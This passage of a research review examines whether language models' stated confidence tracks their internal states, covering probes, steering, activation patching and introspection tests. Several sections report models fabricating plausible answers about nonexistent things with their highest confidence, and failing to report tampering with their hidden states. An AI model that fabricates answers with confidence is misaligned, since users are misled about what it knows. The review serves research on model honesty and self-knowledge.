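3. After many questions, average the hidden states that came before right answers, and separately average those that came before wrong answers.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, along which the states before right answers tend to lie further than the states before wrong ones.
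5. Score a new question by how far along this direction its hidden state lies.

With $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ for the two averages, $w$ for their difference and $m$ for the point halfway between them, the score of a hidden state $h$ is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - m) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average hidden state is (4, 1) before right answers and (0, −2) before wrong answers. Then $w$ is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the halfway point is (2, −0.5). A new question with the hidden state (5, 0.5) differs from the halfway point by (3, 1), so its score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 3. A second question with the hidden state (1, −1) scores −1.1, so the probe predicts that the model is more likely to get the first question right. The score only ranks questions and is not a probability,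 so the researchers measured its success by AUROC.

They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions, set aside for this purpose, to choose which layer to read from. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. Finding the direction took little data. The probe already worked well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with all 48,540.

### From trivia to other questions

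The researchers computed the direction from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. These asked for a notable person's birth year, the country a city is in, the answer to a short sum, the country that won an Olympic event, and the solution to a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics. In a separate prompt, they asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer the question correctly. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of the stated percentage.

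| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
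| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

On factual questions, the probe beat the model's stated confidence every time. In several cases, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if the model gave nearly the same percentage for every question. The clearest case of stated confidence beating the probe was Llama 3.3 70B on sums, where it had an AUROC of 0.91, the best score in the table.

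The comparison favored the probe, which was trained on thousands of graded answers from the same model, while the model was given no feedback and no examples of good ratings. But those answers were all to trivia questions, so the probe must have learned something more general to rank the city questions so well, even if that was only how hard a question looks.

On GSM8K the probe did little better than guessing. The prompt may partly explain this. Its examples gave only the final number, so the models presumably tried to answer immediately, and they got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. The result doesn't show how well a probe would do if the model could reason first.

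The hidden states still contain some information about success on these problems. When the researchers turned the scores into predictions of right or wrong, a direction computed from GSM8K itself was correct 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the direction from trivia. These figures presumably give equal weight to right and wrong answers, since always predicting "wrong" would otherwise do better for some of the models. Directions from the narrower sets of questions mostly had little in common, so some of them probably captured cues specific to one kind of question.

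Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know", even though the prompt pressed them to answer in a set format. The probe gave these questions very low scores, generally lower than questions the models tried to answer and got wrong. Low scores are partly to be expected, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, but that wouldn't explain why the scores were lower than for other wrong answers. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction seems to track something like confidence, and models may decline to answer only when it is very low.

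### When the model reasons first

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested probes on mathematics and programming under more favorable conditions. They trained the probes on graded solutions in these subjects, and some of the models reason at length. They also used logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate successes from failures, whereas the earlier method only subtracts two averages.

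These probes did much better. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature zero, their AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems. On programming problems, AUROC was about 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, although a classifier given only the words of each problem came close, with 0.86 and 0.84.

The results were less encouraging for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues took the majority answer from five attempts at each mathematics problem and trained probes to predict whether that answer would be correct. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

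| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. Longer reasoning may leave more of the outcome undecided at the point where the probe is applied. The neural network's score of 0.76 at high effort suggests that the information may instead still be there, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

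There is little evidence for either explanation. One of the three problem sets in these averages is AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so that part of the average depends on two failures.

A test on 2,975 other competition problems gives stronger evidence. The probes predicted the model's success rate on each problem, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The neural network didn't recover the signal this time, with a correlation of 0.11 at high effort. A model that is about to reason at length may therefore have less information on which to base an advance T or F than one that answers straight away.

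### What the stated percentage leaves out

In the July 2026 experiment on five open models, Kale compared probes with the models' own reports, which Lugoloobi and colleagues had not done. Kale applied the probes to the hidden state at the end of the prompt for advance confidence, immediately before the model began to write its percentage.

Compared with the model's reported percentage, the best probe raised AUROC by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics, and lowered ECE by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.01 respectively. The better calibration is expected, because the probes had learned from graded answers. The gains in AUROC show that the model's hidden state contained information about which answers would be right that its reported percentage didn't reflect.

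Some of that information may have been lost only when the model's probabilities were reduced to a single answer. Kale didn't compare the probes with a finer measure, such as the probability of "Yes". In Xia and colleagues' word-naming experiment, that probability predicted success when the stated number did not.

Kale then tried to predict, before the answer, the verdict that a probe would reach after it. The procedure begins with a probe trained on hidden states from after the answer, where predictions of correctness are more accurate. For each training question $i$, this later probe gives a probability $t_i$ that the answer is right. Kale next trained an early probe, which reads only the state from before the answer, to produce an estimate $\hat c_i$ as close as possible to $t_i$, by minimising

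$$\sum_i (\hat c_i - t_i)^2.$$

On a new question, the early probe works alone, and the model doesn't have to answer.

This could help because a grade is only right or wrong, so a lucky guess gets the same grade as a fact the model has learned well. The later probe might score the guess 0.55 and the learned fact 0.95, which gives the early probe more information about how they differ. The table shows the average AUROCs.

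| Questions | Early probe, trained on grades | Early probe, trained on later verdicts | Later probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the new training closed 58% of the gap between early and later probes on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. (Kale gives 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps from averaging the percentages for individual models.)

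Both early probes read the same hidden states, so the probe trained on grades must have failed to extract the extra information. A probe's score is therefore a minimum estimate of what a hidden state contains. The improved probes also worked on new question sets in the same subject, but the benefit was inconsistent when Kale applied them to a different subject, much as the trivia direction failed on GSM8K.

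An experimenter may still learn as much from sampling as from a probe. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a small model that runs through its layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, using only replies that hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But once Kirin took into account the agreement among several finished answers, the probe added nothing measurable to decisions about when to abstain. The probe's advantage was that it could give an early warning from a single unfinished reply.

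### Why two studies found such poor reports

Two studies from 2026 found stated confidence less reliable than most of the experiments so far did. In one, it barely followed the model's token probabilities, and in the other, it was highest when the model was making things up.

In August, Zhang and colleagues compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The average correlation between the rating and the probability the model gave its chosen answer was 0.135, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. For three of the models, they added an instruction to make the rating reflect the probabilities from the final layer, but it made no significant difference.

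This result measures agreement between two signals, either of which may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. It doesn't measure correctness, so it doesn't contradict an AUROC above 0.5. Chat models often gave nearly all their probability to one option and rated most answers close to 10. When both numbers hardly vary, a correlation between them is hard to detect. The models also gave their ratings directly after writing their answers, not in advance.

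The choice of internal signal also matters. For open questions, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, reversed so that a higher value meant more agreement. Across the ten chat models from the Llama and Mistral families, its correlation with stated confidence averaged 0.40 on TriviaQA but only 0.08 on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. Testing only on trivia would have made these models' reports look much better.

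Mason and Anand reported in March that the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36 in four model families. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence ratings than right ones. In these models, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer got the higher rating roughly two times out of three.

Their choice of prompts explains much of this. The paper describes the test only briefly, but the prompts included common facts, true but unlikely facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), and questions about things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name. Confidence was highest when the models made up plausible answers to questions of this last kind. TriviaQA has no such questions, so the wrong answers models give on it are mostly failed attempts to recall a real fact.

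Including questions about things that don't exist can lower a model's AUROC sharply, even if its ratings on real questions are as good as before. Suppose a model answers 80 real questions. It gets 60 right and rates each of those answers at 80, and it gets 20 wrong and rates each of those at 70. Every right answer is rated above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Now suppose the model also makes up answers to 60 questions about things that don't exist and rates each at 90. The right answers are still rated above the 20 ordinary errors but below the 60 fabrications, so the AUROC drops to 0.25.

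Mason and Anand also prove that, under their assumptions, a checker who sees only a model's text can't tell an honest answer from a fabrication that would take too much effort to verify. The proof doesn't imply that stated confidence must rise as accuracy falls, and it doesn't rule out ratings that work well on ordinary questions.

The finding still matters to users, who sometimes unknowingly ask about things that don't exist. Mason and Anand asked for confidence in "this answer", so the models reported it with their own fluent inventions already in the context. Asking before the model answers may not help much. In Kale's sample of wrong answers, those with invented facts had the highest average confidence, and that average was higher before the model answered than after.

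### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the model uses it when it writes T or F. In Ma and Rui's couplets, for example, most of their models didn't seem to use the rhyme that a probe could read at the line break.

Kirin states that the probe is external to the model and that the experiments do not show that the model uses the signal. Attempts to use the signal, such as shifting hidden states along directions found by probes, did not improve the model's answers, though Kirin notes that other methods might succeed.

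Even if the letters closely match a probe's scores, only an intervention can show whether the letters depend on the signal.

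## Testing whether internal states cause the report

If changing a hidden state changes the model's reported confidence while the prompt stays the same, the report depends on that state somehow. It is harder to rule out that any disturbance at the same place would have had the same effect.

### How to change a hidden state

The simplest method is to add a direction to the hidden state, which researchers call steering. As with the simple trivia probe, the direction is the difference between two averages, here the average hidden state when the model reported high confidence minus the average when it reported low confidence. With $h$ for the hidden state at some token and layer, $v$ for this difference and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, the new state is

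$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should raise the reported confidence, and a negative one should lower it.

The experimenter can also copy states between runs. They can damage the input, restore a single state from the undamaged run, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. They can also swap states between two questions, or replace a state with its average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to the current question.

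The third method uses attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The experimenter sets the attention between two positions to zero, so that information can't pass directly between them. Attention never carries information backwards, so a token's hidden state can't contain information from the text after it.

### Confidence that forms after the answer

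*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used all of these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions. It then received each question again with its answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon.

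Gemma might compute its confidence at that final colon, when it has to give a rating, or it might compute it earlier and retrieve the result. Checking for a confidence signal at the line break after the answer can distinguish these possibilities. Nothing before the line break mentions confidence, so a signal there can't be preparation for a rating.

The steering direction came from comparing 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, even though the change was only 6% or 15% of the hidden state's typical size. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, as expected if the signal forms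 at the line break and moves to the colon later.

They then replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma no longer had information about what the answer was. Its confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

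The state at the line break might contain the answer itself rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped these states between questions of similar length, leaving the question and answer in each prompt unchanged. When a question with a high rating received the state from one with a low rating, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings.

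Blocking attention between tokens, in a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, showed part of the route by which information about the answer reaches the rating. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. Each block left most ratings unchanged, so the line break is probably one of several routes.

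Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal was just a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six such summaries, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%.

The ratings therefore draw on something beyond token probabilities, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the ratings.

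The line break also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. In Magistral, however, replacing the state at the line break with an average had no effect, probably because the reasoning text held the same information.

### No effect from the state before the answer

The most important result for advance reports is that the researchers found no effect on the later rating when they repeated three of their interventions at the colon just before the answer.

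| Position changed | Adding a confidence direction | Restoring the original state | Replacing it with an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Line break after the answer | Rating shifted | Partial recovery | Partial disruption |
| Token after the line break | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Colon before the rating | Rating shifted | Nearly full recovery | Partial disruption |

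The state before the answer did contain some relevant information. A probe there explained about 20% of the variation in the later ratings, compared with about 75% for a probe at the line break. (These probes were tuned differently from the ones behind the 38% figure.) But changing the state before the answer had no effect on the rating, so the information there apparently contributed little to Gemma's report after answering.

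Gemma's answer was already in the prompt, so the model could judge it by reading it. It can't do that when it has to write T or F first. The mechanism at the line break therefore can't produce an advance report, because it needs a finished answer to evaluate. The experiment doesn't show how an advance report works, and it doesn't rule out that such a report depends on the model's state before the answer.

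### A state before the answer that affects abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also led by Kumaran, found that the state before the answer made a large difference. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four options and could choose a fifth to abstain. The researchers told the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. They steered the state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model directly produces its choice.

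Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59% (about 99 of 168) with low-confidence steering to 54% (about 250 of 465) with high-confidence steering. About half of the additional answers were right, twice the rate expected from guessing among four options, so the low-confidence steering had made Gemma withhold many answers it could have got right.

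The team also read the hidden state before the answer in a version without the option to abstain. This state explained 39% of the variation in the confidence that Gemma later stated in a separate prompt that included its answer, and 58% of the variation in a confidence measure based on the probabilities of the options. The hidden state at the last token of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of the variation in either measure.

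The two papers conflict less than they seem to. When the options are in the prompt, the model can compare them. Its whole answer is a single digit, so the forward pass that produces this digit has to determine the answer. With an open trivia question, later tokens can still change the answer.

The measured outcomes also differ. Gemma's decision to abstain came directly from the state the researchers had changed, while its confidence rating in the other paper came from a later position, after a complete answer. The abstention experiment didn't test whether steering before the answer would also change a rating made afterwards.

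Open questions can leave a signal despite the near-zero result before the options appeared. In the trivia experiment, which had no options, the state just before the answer explained about a fifth of the variation in later ratings. The near-zero result came from a token where Gemma still had the options to read and wasn't about to answer.

This experiment is encouraging because an advance T or F resembles abstention in its timing. But the steering direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers built it by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favored its best option over abstaining with questions where it favored that option only weakly. Adding the direction could work partly by making the model less likely to write "5", the number for abstaining. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two groups of questions differed more in confidence in the best option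 (0.64 and 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27).

### Known and unknown names

The closest causal evidence on advance reports comes from research on how models recognise names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

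They used sparse autoencoders to find directions related to this distinction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. A feature is active when it contributes to the sum. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active mostly on known names of all four types, including LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". Another was active mostly on unknown names, including an invented player called Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

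These features influenced whether the model would answer. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, many more than usual. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown instead of refusing, but it reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

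The researchers then asked a question very close to an advance T or F: "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with the type and name changed each time. They measured the difference $\Delta$ between the model's raw scores for Yes and No, which gives the equivalent of P(T):

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If $\Delta$ falls from 2 to 1, for example, this probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Adding the unknown-name feature to known names lowered $\Delta$, and adding the known-name feature to unknown names raised it slightly. Even with neither feature added, the model was more likely to answer Yes than No for unknown names.

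An internal signal at the name can therefore affect a report that the model makes before stating any fact. But this required a change about twice the typical size of the hidden state, compared with 6% or 15% of that size in the experiment on stated confidence. The question was also about knowing a name, and a model can know who someone is without knowing the fact the user wants.

The researchers found that the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. A model steered this way might actually be less able to answer, in which case a move towards No would be correct. The researchers didn't check whether the change in the report matched the change in ability.

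*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the study that found "rabbit" in the hidden states before the model wrote the line of verse, reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question. Features for known names and answers suppressed them.

Claude normally declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, since it had no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

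The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. If an advance report depended on them, Claude could write T before a wrong answer just because it recognised the name. The T would reflect a real internal state, but one of familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of the fact.

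Lindsey and colleagues caution that these features are only part of the explanation. They needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. These experiments measured whether Claude answered, not how confident it said it was.

### When models fail to report a change

The evidence is much less encouraging when researchers ask models directly about changes to their internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered hidden states in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether its computation had changed. For comparison, Ferrara asked each model the same question in unaltered runs.

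No model's answers distinguished the two kinds of run. For Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which Ferrara tested most heavily, the pooled AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Whether or not anything had changed, Qwen almost always said that nothing had, and Mistral usually said that something had. The evidence is weaker for the other six models, which produced 10 to 88 usable pairs each.

Probes of the hidden states detected the change with 96% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral; guessing would give 50%. After Ferrara trained a version of Qwen to report such changes, it correctly classified all 200 test runs, 100 of them unaltered and 100 with alterations it hadn't seen in training. So the original model's failure wasn't due to missing information or an insensitive test.

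In one partial exception, the ordinary Qwen model kept saying that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in this answer was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.65. An experimenter testing whether a hidden state affects a T or F answer should therefore measure P(T) as well as the printed letter.

Detecting tampering is a different task from judging the next answer. A model could fail Ferrara's test and still write T or F according to its uncertainty about a trivia question. Qwen's lower confidence doesn't show that it monitored its own state either, because the alteration may have disrupted how it produced its confidence rating.

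General disruption can confound any steering experiment. In most of Ferrara's models, a random change led to more reports of tampering than the targeted change did. A common control is to add a random direction of the same size as the targeted one, but two changes of equal size can disturb the model's output by very different amounts. Ferrara tried to match the amount of disturbance instead, which worked well for Qwen but not for Mistral.

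### When the question changes the state

Asking a model to report a state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with four states related to mood and behaviour, such as wellbeing and interest, rather than confidence. They generated 100 conversations with each of eight open models and trained probes for the four states. After each reply, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation. They took probe readings over the reply, before asking the question, and again just before the model wrote its rating.

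The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the readings when the conversation continued without it. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them by the same amount, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

The rating question also changed the order of the probe readings, which does more harm than a uniform shift that preserves it. Readings at the start of consecutive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50, but readings with and without the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12. Where the rating was significantly linked to the matching probe, the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the rating's variation after the question but only 2.0% before it. Some of the link after the question may arise because the probe picks up the number that the model is about to write.

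Steering nevertheless changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. An intervention can therefore change a report even if the report barely follows the model's earlier state in ordinary use. The ratings also weren't very specific, since the rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

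The results may not carry over to confidence, and Martorell and Bianchi used compressed versions of the models, which could have affected both the probes and the ratings. But the same problem could arise with an advance report. If the model gives its T or F in one conversation and its answer in another, the request for a letter may put it in a different state from the one that produces the answer. An experimenter can check whether the same probe, read at the end of the question in both conversations, ranks the questions in the same order.

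### Testing an advance T or F directly

The choice of token matters when intervening on an advance report. The hidden state at the last token before the letter directly produces the letter, so a strong enough push there will almost certainly change it, which would show very little about uncertainty. A more informative test would change the state earlier, for example at the name in the question, after the model has read the instruction to write T or F. The effect would then have to pass through the rest of the network to reach the letter.

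The experimenter should also have the model answer the questions under the same intervention. Suppose that, for a set of familiar names, P(T) averages 0.85 and the model gets 80% of the answers right. After the experimenter adds an unknown-name direction, P(T) falls to 0.50. If the share of right answers falls to 45%, the report has moved with the model's ability to answer. If the share stays at 80%, the direction has lowered P(T) without making the answers worse, and the model has become underconfident.

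Both outcomes would show that the state can influence the letter, but only the first would suggest that the letter follows the model's chance of success. Even then, the direction might affect the letter and the answers separately. The experimenter could try several directions and strengths, including random directions that reduce accuracy by the same amount, and look for cases where one changes without the other. If P(T) falls only with the unknown-name direction, the letter probably depends on how familiar the name seems rather than on a general estimate of success.

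## Does the model know itself, or only judge the question?

If the letter depends on how familiar a name seems, it may be better evidence about the name than about the model. Some questions are obscure or difficult for almost anyone, and a model could write F before those and T before the rest without drawing on any uncertainty of its own. Its letters would often be right, just as a quiz writer can guess which questions contestants will get wrong without having met them.

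A LessWrong user called rictic reported that GPT-3 could often separate nonsense from sensible questions by replying "yo be real" to the nonsense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned this in June 2022. He suspected that GPT-3 was really separating unusual questions from ordinary ones. People also say things like "yo be real" in response to questions that nobody could be expected to answer, so Davis's prompt allowed three replies: the answer if GPT-3 knew it, "I don't know" if the question made sense but GPT-3 didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense.

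GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" to some very easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It answered seven questions and got five right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 distinguished the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and that the sample of about 25 questions was very small.

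Some of the replies fit either explanation. GPT-3 wrote "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. That is a sensible distinction, but GPT-3 could have made it just by judging that the lobster question is stranger.

Other users who tried rictic's prompt disagreed about what the replies meant. One asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, got "yo be real", and concluded that GPT-3 treated anything it didn't know as nonsense. Another asked the same question several times, got several different sets of names and only sometimes "yo be real", and blamed unlucky sampling. With "don't know" added as a permitted reply, GPT-3 answered the Harding question with "don't know" in one run and "yo be real" in another.

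### Why a good score does not settle it

A larger sample would not have been enough, because a model can score well on every usual measure just by judging the question. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half about famous people and half about obscure ones, and bases its advance confidence only on which group the question belongs to:

| Subject | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
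| Famous | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Obscure | 30% | 30 | 70 |

The model's calibration is perfect, and its AUROC of 0.81 is higher than any score for advance reports in Kale's experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But anyone who knew the model's record on the two groups could have given the same percentages.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes one model's confidence from a problem's difficulty for a population of models. A model may be confident on a problem that most models get wrong, or unsure on one that most get right. These cases are the most useful for testing whether a confidence report is about the model rather than only the problem.

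*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence with the fame of the subject and with whether the model knew the fact. Claude's confidence followed both about equally, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.39. The confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely than knowledge. Models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, and ratings varied little with fame within each group. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. The paper calls this weak but genuine introspective access, though it could also mean that some facts about obscure subjects are easier for every model.

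### Comparing the model with an outsider

If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this idea to define introspection in *Looking Inward*. In their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

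*Looking Inward* trained models to answer questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they hadn't yet answered. It also trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour from the same facts about it. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

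Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude, with no questions asking it to predict its own behaviour. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

These results are encouraging for advance reports, but the predictions concerned very short replies. The models did no better than guessing the most common response when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a reply. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its next few words internally, which would explain why its predictions fail for long replies. A T also requires more than predicting the words, because the answer has to be true. Binder and colleagues describe the results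 of earlier comparisons of this kind on factual questions, by Kadavath and colleagues, as mixed but generally positive.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best merely because no other model in the comparison is similar enough to it. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For pairs of nearly identical sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, they measured each model's preference directly from its probabilities:

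$$\Delta = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

Song and colleagues also asked the model about the sentences, for instance which was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should follow its own $\Delta$ more closely than the $\Delta$ of a very similar model. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. On grammar, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. They accept that larger, closed models might do better, and the experiment didn't test whether models can predict their own errors.

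Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Masked by Consensus*, though with probes instead of the model's own reports. They trained probes on hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own states, and others read those of a different model that had seen the same question. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

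Over all questions, the outside probes did about as well in most cases as probes on the model's own states. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that predicted the outside model's success would usually predict the first model's success too. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own states did better on all three sets of factual questions, but not on mathematics. The gain was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA when they added a larger model to the comparison.

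Restricting the test to disagreements puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any sign that it will succeed points to the wrong prediction. But this disadvantage can only arise if the outside model's states contain information about its own success, so the gap is still evidence of private information in at least one of the models. The difference between subjects makes sense because the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends largely on its structure, which any model can read, while each model has retained a somewhat different set of facts.

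The model's private signal adds only a little to what the question alone reveals. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of programming problems performed nearly as well as their probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

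An experimenter can apply the same idea to the letters themselves by collecting P(T) and answers from two models of similar ability and keeping the questions that exactly one of them got right. The experimenter then converts each model's P(T) values to ranks, because one model may write T more readily than the other. If both reports reflect only general difficulty, the model that was right should have the higher rank about half the time. If it has the higher rank on 130 of 200 such questions, the reports contain information specific to each model. That information could still be a model's general knowledge about itself, such as having learned in training that it is good at sport.

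### Ranking questions by difficulty for oneself

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) showed each model four multiple-choice questions from MMLU with their answers, and asked it to rank them from easiest to hardest for itself. They then had the model answer each question separately. They counted questions it got right as easier than those it got wrong, and ordered questions with the same result by the number of tokens it wrote.

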